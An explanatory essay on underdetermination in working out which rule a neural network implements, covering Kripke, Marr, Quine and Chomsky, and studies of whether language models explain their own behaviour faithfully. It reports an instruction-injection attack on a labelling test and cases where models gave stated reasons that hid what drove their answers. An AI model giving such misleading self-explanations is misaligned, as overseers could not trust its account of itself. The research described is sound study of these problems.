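# Underdetermination in judging which rule a neural network implements

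## When a stated rule and a network agree on every test

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence fits more than one hypothesis. It arises when someone asks which rule an artificial neural network implements, where a rule is a general description of how the network's outputs depend on its inputs. If an examiner tests a proposed rule on some inputs and the network's outputs match its predictions, the match also supports other rules that predict the same outputs. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, can also produce a self-explanation, which is a statement in words of the rule or reasons behind their own outputs. This statement may sound right and pass every test but still be wrong.

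Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, give the example of a language model that labels strings of five words True or False. Suppose its labels match the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" on every string tested, and the model also states that rule when asked. It could still be following the rule "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that has never appeared in a test. The two rules give different labels only on strings that contain "zyrpluk" but not "lizard". Sherburn and colleagues grant that the longer rule looks unlikely, given what models learn from ordinary text, but it is logically possible, and perfect accuracy on the tests does not rule it out.

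### What a network consists of

A neural network is a calculation on lists of numbers. The input, here a string of words, first becomes such a list, which then passes through a series of layers, each containing many units. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed operation to the total, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. The result, called the unit's activation, goes on to the next layer. In a language model, the last layer produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The activations change with each input, while the weights stay the same. This distinction matters here, and it also holds for current models, which contain other operations too.

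A training procedure adjusts a network's weights a little at a time until the outputs suit the training examples. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, stress how unusual this is for computer science, because the solution to a problem takes the form of billions of weighted connections and no programmer chose the algorithm. An examiner with full access can read every weight and activation and rerun the entire calculation as often as they like, but they lack a description of it in terms a person could use. Outsiders often have only the outputs, since many companies keep the weights of their leading models private.

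### Rules that agree on the inputs tested

A stated rule can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. In output underdetermination, candidate rules, meaning rules that fit all the evidence so far, agree on the tested inputs but give different outputs on others. In procedural underdetermination, two procedures give the same output on every possible input but take different steps to get there. Testing more inputs can reduce output underdetermination if the candidates give different outputs on them, but it can't reduce procedural underdetermination.

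The lizard case is output underdetermination, and a rough count shows its scale. Sherburn and colleagues built their strings mostly from a list of the 1,000 most common English words, leaving out words like "the" and "of". Five places with 1,000 choices each make 10^15 possible strings, ignoring the digits and French words that they also used. If an examiner tests a million strings, nearly 10^15 remain, each of which could be True or False, so 2^(10^15 − 10^6) different assignments of labels fit the results. Almost all of them have no description shorter than a list of their labels, and no one would propose them as the rule. But the tests alone don't determine the rule, so anyone who settles on "contains the word 'lizard'" is also relying on some preference for simple rules, or on a belief about what training tends to produce.

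Where the test strings come from matters as much as how many there are. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training or reference examples, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. "Zyrpluk" is on neither of the word lists, so in-distribution testing would never include it. Similarly, testers who use only lower-case strings cannot tell whether the rule "contains the word 'dog'" is case-sensitive. They would need a string containing "DOG". Sherburn and colleagues therefore altered their inputs in 15 different ways, including swapping "cat" for the Spanish "gato", misspelling "receive" and splitting "frog" into "fro g". Each alteration tests for rival rules that somebody had thought of, but nobody would think to test "zyrpluk".

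In *What is Cognitive Science?*, a lecture text of the late 1990s, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn illustrates how little a regularity may mean when all the observations come from one setting. Someone finds a box that puts out electrical pulses. A double pulse usually comes just before a single one, except after two long-short pairs, when the order reverses. The pattern is reliable and would be easy to model on a computer, but it reveals almost nothing about how the box works. The box transmits English words in Morse code, in which a double pulse is "i", a single pulse is "e" and the two long-short pairs are "c", so the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the same box were given German words to send, the pattern would disappear, even with the wiring unchanged.

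The best-known example of output underdetermination is older than language models and comes from arithmetic. The philosopher Saul Kripke published it in 1982, and Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply it to language models. Imagine a person who has done plenty of additions but never one involving a number as large as 57. Now the person meets 68 + 57 and answers 125. Every answer the person has ever given also fits another function, which Kripke named quus:

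x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

By quus, the answer to the new problem is 5. Quus and addition agree on all 3,249 (57 × 57) ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, so checking every one of those pairs would not distinguish them. One more probe (an input chosen to test a hypothesis about the network) can do so, since 57 and 0 give 57 by addition and 5 by quus. But that probe does not rule out a version of quus with its threshold at 58, and a probe that rules out that version leaves others with higher thresholds. Kripke went much further, doubting whether any fact makes it true that a person means addition by "plus", but the point about evidence does not depend on that doubt.

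Barman and colleagues treat a network's training data as the counterpart of the person's past additions. They add that success on a batch of out-of-distribution inputs does not change the situation in principle, because it only makes a finite record longer. This is logically correct, but it is equally true of every generalisation in science. It may still matter especially for networks, because with them the strange alternatives sometimes turn out to be real. Barman and colleagues report addition models that are almost always right on numbers of the lengths they met in training, but whose accuracy collapses on longer ones. Although those models do not answer 5, they have something like a threshold, and tests below it would not have revealed it.

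### Procedures that agree on every input

One way to add 27 and 64 is by columns. The 7 and 4 make 11, so you write 1 and carry 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make 9, which gives 91. Another way is to start at 64 and count up by one 27 times. Done without mistakes, the two methods give the same answer for every pair of whole numbers, so an examiner who sees only questions and answers could never learn which method produced them, however many questions they asked. But the methods differ in their intermediate steps, since nothing in the counting method corresponds to the carried 1, and counting passes through 78, which the column method never produces.

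Two rules or programs are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) calls this the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, since infinitely many algorithms share any given table of inputs and outputs. No general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs with infinitely many inputs are equivalent in this sense. With finitely many inputs, we can compare the outputs one by one, but this can take too long. At a million comparisons a second, checking all 10^15 five-word strings from a 1,000-word vocabulary would take about 32 years.

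Two programs are intensionally equivalent if they reach the same outputs by the same procedure, with corresponding intermediate steps. Column addition and counting up are extensionally but not intensionally equivalent. The terms come from two ideas of what a function is, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) compares. One idea treats a function as a set of input-output pairs, so x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1 are the same function. The other treats a function as a rule for getting from input to output, and then there is a good case for counting them as two functions, because the second adds two and then subtracts one.

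In the study of networks, "intensional" equivalence means sameness of procedure. Philosophers of language usually call functions intensionally equivalent if they give the same values in every possible world. "The highest mountain on earth" and "the highest mountain in the Himalayas" both refer to Everest, but they aren't equivalent in this sense, because they would refer to different mountains if some mountain in America were taller than Everest. The expressions x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1 are equivalent in the philosophers' sense, because arithmetic is the same in every possible world, but not in the sense used for networks, because they reach the result by different steps.

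Procedural underdetermination also arises outside arithmetic lessons. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two tiny networks of noisy units, one whose units feed back into each other and one in which the signal runs down a chain in a single direction. When an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, the two networks have exactly the same probabilities of every response, so no number of such trials favours one over the other. Recording one interior unit, even with a sensor that makes errors, brings the expected evidence to odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. These are toy systems designed to match, but they prove that behaviour can carry no evidence about procedure, even without any training to deceive.

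### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's two equivalences

Cognitive scientists faced this problem long before there were language models to study, because they too had to infer a procedure from behaviour. Much of their vocabulary is now used in work on networks. In the book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for understanding a machine that processes information, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The computational level concerns what the register does and why. It adds, because addition fits shoppers' expectations that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods makes no difference, that paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and that returning an item cancels its price. The algorithmic level concerns how the register represents numbers and what steps it takes to add them, typically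 using decimal digits and carrying. The implementation level concerns the wheels or transistors that carry out those steps.

Marr thought of the levels as only loosely connected. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the register, in very different material. One computation can also have several algorithms. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had already given the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. A digital computer calculates it with a fast step-by-step method, while an optical device does it in parallel with a laser. According to Ku and colleagues, the computational level in a language model starts from the training objective of predicting the next piece of text, and the implementation level is the weights and units. The algorithmic level lies between them,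 and most questions about self-explanation belong there.

Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, drew a related line between two ways in which a model can match the mind it is a model of. Weak equivalence is extensional equivalence: the same input-output behaviour. Strong equivalence requires the same algorithm, the same data structures and the same functional architecture, by which he meant the basic operations that the system has available. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, line the two schemes up, with weak equivalence as agreement at Marr's computational level and strong equivalence as agreement at the algorithmic level. (They go on to rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for a looser one of their own, so the word needs some care in recent writing.)

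The alignment is useful but not exact. Marr's computational level includes the reason a computation is appropriate, and two systems can have the same outputs without sharing that reason. At the algorithmic level, the child and the cash register may share an algorithm by Marr's standard, but Pylyshyn would also require them to use the same basic operations. Intensional equivalence, as the term is used for networks, is closer to Marr's standard because it compares the steps regardless of which basic operations make them up.

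Pylyshyn was right to insist that a theory should specify how finely the steps have to correspond. Someone who claims that a system "follows a set of rules" may mean only that the rules, taken together, describe its behaviour. Planets follow rules in this sense without consulting them. Or the person may mean that each rule corresponds to something inside the system. Replacing 40 rules with 30 that produce exactly the same behaviour would then make it a different claim about a different system. The same problem arises in research on neural networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines networks that learn addition in which the total wraps around, as on a clock face. It attributes much of the confusion over whether they all learn the same solution to comparisons made at different levels of abstraction. Networks with different circuits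 can share a more abstract strategy.

Marr and Pylyshyn both believed that behaviour can be evidence about procedure, if "behaviour" includes more than right answers. It could include timing, for example. A person who counts up should take longer to add 27 than to add 3, while a person who works in columns should not take nine times as long. Timing is less useful for networks, since a model with a fixed number of layers runs through the same layers whether the numbers are small or large. Errors are more promising, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. Ku and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Reliable counting, one letter at a time, would not produce a gap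 like that. But the model's outputs here differ from those of true counting, so this is evidence against a rule that gets the outputs wrong, and errors cannot distinguish two procedures that never make any.

### What an evaluator wants a rule for

People who evaluate networks mostly want a stated rule because it saves testing. If "contains the word 'lizard'" is right, it gives the label of any of the 10^15 strings without running the model. If the model instead follows the rule that includes "zyrpluk", the "lizard" rule mislabels some strings that nobody tested. This hardly matters for a classifier of word lists. It matters more when the untested case is a request that a deployed system will receive next year, or when somebody has planted the unusual word on purpose. He et al. mention audits of this sort, which look for a hidden mechanism behind harmless behaviour.

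Evidence about which procedure a network uses can help an evaluator predict its outputs on untested inputs, even though procedural and output underdetermination are distinct problems. If two procedures agree on every input, someone who wants only to predict outputs doesn't need to know which one is present, but an evaluator is rarely justified in assuming such complete agreement. For example, a network that has memorised all 3,249 sums of numbers below 57 and one that adds in columns will give the same answers on tests below 57, but will behave very differently on 68 + 57. Finding the carried digit inside the second network would be a reason to trust it on sums that nobody has tried. Some people also want to know the procedure for its own sake, since on some theories whether a system is conscious depends on how it computes.

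It is unclear whether a network's own explanation helps settle which rule it implements. Sherburn and colleagues, who found GPT-4 much better than GPT-3 at stating classification rules, treat a correct statement as necessary but not sufficient for faithful self-explanation. The model might be writing the sentence most likely to follow the examples, as an outside reader could, without drawing on the process that produced its labels. Whether that would count against the stated rule depends on what makes a rule correct. On the behavioural view, a stated rule is correct if it predicts the network's outputs across a wide enough range of inputs, including unusual ones. On the causal view, it is correct only if it describes the internal states and steps that produce those outputs. On the indeterminacy view, all the facts about a network's behaviour and internal workings may still leave several rules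 equally correct, in which case the network's explanation has no single right answer.

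## The view that a stated rule is right if it predicts behaviour

On the behavioural view, one finds out whether a stated rule is right by comparing its predictions with the network's outputs. The argument for this view is based on how people use networks. A doctor who reads a network's diagnoses, for example, deals only with outputs. If the stated rule correctly predicts the network's output for every possible patient, the doctor can plan around the diagnoses as well as someone who understood every weight. On this argument, two people who agree about all those outputs but disagree about the steps that produce them have no practical question left to settle.

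Anyone who can send inputs to a model can also test a stated rule by its predictions, even without access to the weights. A wrong prediction is clear evidence against the rule. Evidence from inside the network is harder to interpret, because a researcher first has to decide which activations stand for which part of the rule.

Researchers usually call an explanation faithful if it describes what produces the output, but they measure this in different ways. Sherburn and colleagues measure it by behaviour alone, counting an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes what the model does on a wide enough range of new inputs, both in and out of distribution.

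### Rules that fit and rules that guide

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a classic defence of this view in a dispute about grammar. His *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970) imagines two grammars of English, one in the style of the old Latin grammarians and one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. The two are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, because a rule fits behaviour whenever it describes it truly. But each grammar guides only the boys who learned from it, because a rule guides behaviour only if it helps cause it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native speakers, who mostly learned from neither, just as the law of falling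 bodies fits a falling stone.

Quine held that a rule guides someone only if they know it and can state it. Noam Chomsky and his followers believed in something between merely fitting rules and being guided by them: native speakers unconsciously follow one particular set of rules, and linguists should find out which. Quine asked what the evidence for this could be, since speakers' judgements about which sentences are well formed cannot distinguish between two grammars that agree on every sentence. He didn't dismiss the idea, but he insisted that somebody had to specify a test, and suggested that one might use speakers' willingness to accept certain transformations of a sentence or certain inferences from it.

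Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while another divides it into A and BC. Quine also considered asking native speakers which division is the real one. He objected that the linguist doesn't yet know what would make a division "real", so the linguist doesn't understand the question and can't get the missing standard from the speakers' answers. The same problem arises if someone asks a language model whether it adds in columns or by counting up. The reply is useful only if the questioner can say what, apart from the reply, would make it true. Someone who holds the behavioural view will conclude that we should treat a model's explanations of itself as claims about its outputs, because we know how to check those.

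Chomsky replied that this was only the underdetermination found in every science. Physicists also have to choose between theories that fit all their data, and they don't conclude that there is no fact about which is true. Linguists can also draw on evidence beyond English speakers' judgements about English. If all humans share an inborn capacity for language, facts about Japanese can count against a grammar of English. The historian of cognitive science Margaret Boden wrote that Chomsky still could not meet Quine's challenge 20 years later, a charge Chomsky addressed in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King (2019) reports a general consensus that Chomsky did answer Quine, but disagrees with it.

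Chomsky seems right that two rules can agree on every output while there is still a fact about which one a system uses. But his reply works only where there is evidence beyond the outputs, which is what Quine was asking for. Someone with access to a network's weights has far more of this evidence than any linguist had in 1970, but someone who sees only the network's outputs may have none, so Quine's caution still applies to them.

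### Stating the rule behind a set of labels

Sherburn and colleagues' dataset, ArticulateRules, tests whether a model can state a rule that fits its own behaviour. It contains 29 rule functions, which are templates such as "starts with the word W" or "contains the word W at least k times". Filling in a template gives a rule for labelling strings True or False. A model is given a few dozen labelled strings and then either labels a new string, chooses between two statements of the rule, or states the rule in its own words.

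Most of the 15 alterations, which the researchers call adversarial attacks, are changes such as misspellings, but one replaces the string with an instruction to label it True. This attack succeeded against GPT-3 about 93% of the time, so the rule "contains the word 'lizard'" would have described GPT-3's behaviour poorly on such strings, even if it fitted the ordinary ones well.

The researchers first gave the examples in the prompt, without further training, to five OpenAI models. For each model, they picked the three rules that it classified best on ordinary strings and averaged its results over those three. The two smallest models never stated a rule correctly. The results for the other three were:

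| Model | Labelling ordinary strings | Labelling altered strings | Choosing between two rules | Stating the rule freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

The figures in the last column correspond to 1, 7 and 69 correct statements out of 96. They probably overstate the models' ability, because they cover only each model's best rules. The models are also several generations old, since most of the work was complete by June 2023. Curie's 1% is hard to interpret because Curie mislabelled about a quarter of the altered strings, so the intended rule did not describe its behaviour well. On the behavioural view, Curie's failure to state that rule therefore doesn't show that it failed to explain its own behaviour.

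To get a cleaner test, Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) to label strings well. After 300 examples it was more than 90% accurate on 20 of the 29 rule functions. They kept the ten on which it made no mistakes and trained it on altered strings too. Its accuracy then exceeded 90% on both ordinary and altered strings for all ten. When they asked it to state the rules, it got none of the ten right in 200 attempts. When it had to choose between two statements, it was right more than half the time for only six of the ten, and only 8% of the time for "does not start with the word W".

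Training the model on correct explanations of the other nine rules barely helped it explain the tenth. Free-form accuracy stayed at zero for seven rules and reached 40% for the best. The model often identified the right word but got the rule wrong. For "does not contain the word 'suffix'", for example, it wrote that the input contains "suffix" and a word starting with "s". Sherburn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that fine-tuning may in effect have attached a simple classifier to the model's final activations, which the parts that generate text could not describe.

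In Quine's terms, the ten rules fitted the fine-tuned model's behaviour, at least on the kinds of string it was trained on, but did not guide it, because it could not state them. GPT-4 could often state its rules, but this does not show that the rules guided it, because a system can state a rule that plays no part in causing its behaviour.

Under the behavioural standard, Sherburn and colleagues would have marked a stated rule correct even if it was not the intended one, as long as it described the model's labels on a wide range of ordinary and altered strings. They looked for such rules in 200 of the 480 free-form statements from the models that had the examples in the prompt, and in hundreds from the fine-tuned models, but found none. Every statement they read either gave the intended rule, sometimes in other words, or gave a rule that contradicted the examples in the prompt.

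This is reassuring about the scoring, but it is little evidence of how common rival rules are. If GPT-4 had been following "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'" and stated "contains 'lizard'", the reviewers would have marked the statement correct. Some results also suggest that the fine-tuned models had learned something narrower than the intended rules. The researchers left one kind of alteration out of the training and then tested the models on it. Accuracy exceeded 90% on all ten rules when the missing kind was the planted instruction, but on only three when it was Markdown formatting, such as asterisks around a word. Choosing unusual inputs that would expose such differences is a separate problem.

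### Predicting the answers to nearby questions

Few decisions follow a rule as simple as "contains the word 'lizard'". If a model explains why it diagnosed a patient with heart disease, the explanation will include some of the factors that mattered, but it won't determine the model's answer for every other patient. The behavioural standard can still apply in a weaker form, under which a good explanation should make the model's other answers easier to predict.

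Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A model answered a yes-or-no question about, say, a patient's heart and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess the first model's answer to a counterfactual question, meaning a variant of the original, about a patient who differed in one or two features. The predictor saw the original question and answer in both conditions, but guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers scored the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

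gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 75% of the time without explanations and 82% of the time with them, it has gained 7 of the 25 percentage points available, a gain of 28%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

The variants came from seven existing datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas, with 1,000 pairs of questions from each. Drawing on existing records made the variants plausible cases. They also had to stay close to the original, because distant questions test things the explanation doesn't cover. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model's explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. This doesn't help someone predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same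 as a dollar bill, which depends on the weight the model would assign to a dollar bill.

Averaged over five predictors, explanations raised prediction accuracy for all 18 models by 4 to 11 percentage points, which is a gain of 11% to 37% on the formula above. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. (Explanations written by a different model helped nearly as much, which bears on whether models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer of their behaviour lacks.) The gain varied widely by dataset, with 43% on the diabetes questions and 6% on the moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations made no detectable difference or lowered accuracy.

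Mayne and colleagues also counted the explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. These made up about 15% of the total for the smallest Qwen model and between 6% and 9% for the leading commercial models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The stated principle predicts the first choice but not the second, while "spare the women" predicts both. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar on the same question.

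This is output underdetermination in a current model, and a behavioural test detected it with one extra question. Most misleading explanations do not seem to hide a bias like this. In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education, but not when they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues think the main problem is that models describe poorly how they handle the relevant factors. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for some of the failures, but not most. For one Gemma model, a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have gained 91%, compared with an actual gain of 35%.

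The size of the gain depends on who is predicting. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test on general-knowledge questions with human participants and two language models as judges. Explanations helped both the people and the models, but they raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15, because the stronger judge could already predict many answers without them. The gain also depended on how the researchers had altered the questions. When they added background facts, for instance, the stronger judge was already right 63% of the time before it saw an explanation, which left less room for improvement. A gain of 30% therefore depends on the observer and the questions as well as the explanation. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single measure of faithfulness, though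 a behaviourist could answer that usefulness always depends on the user.

### Why prediction might not be enough

The main objection to the behavioural view is that successful prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a self-explanation to be right. Sherburn and colleagues say this of their own test, and Mayne and colleagues accept that better prediction does not by itself show that an explanation contains the model's real criteria. For example, if a model's diagnoses followed ordinary medical opinion, any sensible medical explanation would help an observer predict them, even if it did not describe how the model reached them.

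A behaviourist can reply that the objection confuses where a statement came from with whether it is true. A pupil who copies a correct proof from a classmate still has a correct proof. If a model infers from the examples that its labels follow the rule "contains 'lizard'", and they do, its statement about the labels is correct. The statement may be weak evidence that the model can examine itself, which is a separate question.

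The objector might answer that self-explanations usually make claims about causes as well as outputs. For example, a model might write that it diagnosed heart disease because of an abnormal heart trace. The behaviourist can still test causal claims about inputs, in this case by changing the trace, leaving the rest of the patient's record alone and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. But behaviour can't test a claim about the steps between input and output when other steps would have given the same outputs.

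Those steps can make a practical difference, although a behaviourist will deny it. Two programs might always add correctly, one in columns and the other by counting up. If someone edits the first program's table of sums so that 7 + 4 gives 12, it will answer 92 to 27 + 64 instead of 91. The counting program has no such table, so it can't go wrong in this way. Developers change their models all the time, so differences that only show up after a change matter in practice. A behaviourist could count responses to editing as a kind of behaviour, much as Quine was willing to look beyond judgements of well-formedness, but the behavioural view would then start to turn into the causal one.

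If a rule predicts everything a network does, nothing practical remains to dispute. But every real rule has passed only a finite number of tests, and how many it must pass for a given level of confidence is a mathematical question. Evidence about the network's procedure can help with inputs that nobody has tried. The view is therefore stronger as an account of what makes a rule about outputs right than as advice to look only at outputs when judging whether a rule is right.

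### Training a model to score well

If behaviour is the standard, developers can train models to meet it. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka did this with two versions of the open model Tulu-2 in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025). In one task, the model judged whether a message was positive or negative, then named the word that mattered most. The researchers counted this explanation as faithful if hiding the word changed the judgement. To make training examples, they hid each word in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's original answer. They then trained the model to name that word. They called these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because nobody has access to the true ones.

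On the sentiment task, the larger model's score rose from 14% to 26%. When it had to rewrite the message to reverse its own judgement, its score rose from 30% to 60%. Training on the correct sentiment labels did not produce this improvement, so the benefit came from the explanations. The benefit also carried over to explanations of several words and, to some extent, to other styles of explanation. But some scores fell on the other tasks, and most explanations that named a word still failed the test. Only about a third of the training examples passed, presumably because often no single word decides the judgement.

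Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers like those that were rewarded. They inserted a word or a hint into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. One example is a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If inserting "secretly" switches the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the explanation should mention that word. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion when it had changed the answer and for leaving it out when it had not, so the model could not score well by always mentioning the insertion or never mentioning it.

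The measure of success was the correlation between influence and mention, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always go together. With inserted words, the correlation rose from around zero to 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. Cheah and colleagues report up to 0.66 for hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", but they give identical figures for a different training method on a different task, so the results for inserted words are safer to rely on. The other method trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but when explaining an answer, they still failed to mention the influence and often wrote that the word had not affected their decision.

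Cheah and colleagues identified the influential insertions once, before training, and did not update the list as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of these gains may have come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old list, rather than from better explanations. A behaviourist might accept an explanation that became accurate because the behaviour changed to match it, but an auditor who wanted to know how the original model made its decisions would not. The explanations also became shorter, especially when the model did not mention the insertion, which reduces the risk of a wrong mention but gives a human reader less information.

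Training might also teach a model to pass only one particular test. Llama trained on inserted words did slightly better than chance at disclosing hints (0.18), but training on hints did not help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no such transfer in either direction. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, studied transfer more systematically in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Their behavioural tests altered that reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with dots, and measured the effect on the answer. Training on one of these tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second, compared with about 36 expected by chance.

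Sun and colleagues also tested the model internally, by adjusting its weights to make it unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and checking whether its answer changed. Training on the behavioural tests raised this internal score in 40 of 48 cases, so behavioural training seems to do more than teach a model to pass behavioural tests. But the increases were small and uneven. On a set of logic questions, training with the dots test produced 79% of the improvement achieved by training directly on the internal score, while training with a test that cut the reasoning short produced 23%. A developer who has trained a model on one behavioural score can no longer use that score as an independent check, and the other behavioural scores are only partial substitutes.

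## The view that the rule is the causal structure inside the network

On the causal view, a network implements a rule only if its internal states affect one another in the way the rule's steps do. If the rule is column addition, some internal state must stand for the carried digit. The digits in one column must determine that state, and changing it must change the answer in the next column. Quine asked Chomsky's followers for a test that could favour one of two rules that agree on every output, and the causal view therefore offers one.

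### A common cause behind related outputs

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed such a test in 1981, using a toy language with ten names and ten predicates. Joining a name to a predicate makes a sentence, such as "John is bald", so the language has 100 sentences. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out the two theories that Evans compared. One has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. The other has 21 axioms: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for how they combine. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so speakers' answers about what the sentences mean cannot support one theory over the other.

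Evans looked instead at what causes a speaker to understand the sentences. If the list is the right theory, the speaker has 100 separate states, one for each sentence. If the compositional theory is right, the speaker has 20 states, one for each word, and each state helps explain the response to the ten sentences containing that word. Evans thought a full account of the brain would settle the matter, but ordinary observation could also help. A speaker with the 20 states should understand a new sentence after meeting its two words in other sentences. If injury destroys the state for one word, that speaker should stop understanding all ten sentences containing it at the same time.

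Evans called these states tacit knowledge, but he did not think that speakers believe the axioms. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous can use that belief to avoid the food, to warn their family or to murder a rival. The state behind a name only helps the speaker understand sentences, so a speaker can have it without being able to state the axiom. Quine had held that a rule guides only people who can state it, and Evans dropped this requirement. The fine-tuned GPT-3 in Sherburn and colleagues' tests could not state its labelling rules, but by the same reasoning it may still have used them.

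The philosopher Martin Davies turned this into a general requirement in 1987. As Heal (1994) summarises it in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, each proposition of the theory needs its own element inside the person, and the causal relations among these elements must match the logical relations among the propositions. Davies also saw that patterns of loss can be misleading evidence of which axioms a speaker has. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) retells his example of a speaker who has memorised the meanings of all 100 sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. The cells need nutrients, and a failure of supply can wipe out a whole row or column. The speaker then loses ten sentences that share a word, as if they had lost an axiom for that word, though they never had one.

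Davies's remedy was to look at how the speaker revises a meaning. If a speaker with the 20 states learns that a name refers to Harry and not to John, their understanding of all ten sentences should change together, whereas the speaker with the grid would have to correct ten cells. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why a cleverer nutrient story could not defeat this test too. Perhaps one could, but it would have to be far more elaborate. A supply failure only has to stop the cells working, while a mechanism that mimicked revision would have to put the right new meaning into each of them. It would then be hard to deny that the mechanism contained information about the name.

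Switching off a group of units in a network may spoil ten answers because the units hold something that all ten depend on, or only because the later layers cannot work normally without them. Setting the units to a specific new value and correctly predicting the ten new answers is much stronger evidence for the first explanation.

Wright doubted that evidence about causes could favour the compositional theory, because one could keep the list of 100 meanings and add a separate claim that a single brain state contributes to all ten sentences about John. This is a fair objection to the idea that the state is knowledge of what a name means. But if the separate claim has to be added, the list by itself leaves out a fact about the speaker, and the causal view needs only that fact to distinguish two rules with the same outputs.

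Davies denied that networks could meet his standard if they spread each representation over many units. The activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differ from those in "a cup of coffee", so he thought they shared no property that could trigger a common process. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, replies that similar activations are enough if the network processes them in the same way. Suppose a network completes both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris". It might have memorised the two sentences separately, or it might process both through a common component. Changing a common component should change both answers, while changing one memorised sentence should not affect the answer to the other.

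Budding discusses an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change persisted when the prompt was reworded. Budding says this evidence is preliminary, but it favours the view that the model uses a common component across wordings rather than a store of separate sentences.

### Two circuits with the same outputs

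Causal abstraction is a mathematical version of this idea. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside networks. It starts from causal models, which consist of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable, a function that calculates its value from those of other variables. In a causal model of a network, the variables are the activations, and the weights determine the mechanisms. Any algorithm also has a causal model, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, usually with far fewer variables than the network's.

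An intervention changes the mechanisms. In a hard intervention, the examiner fixes a variable at a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and lets the rest of the computation run.

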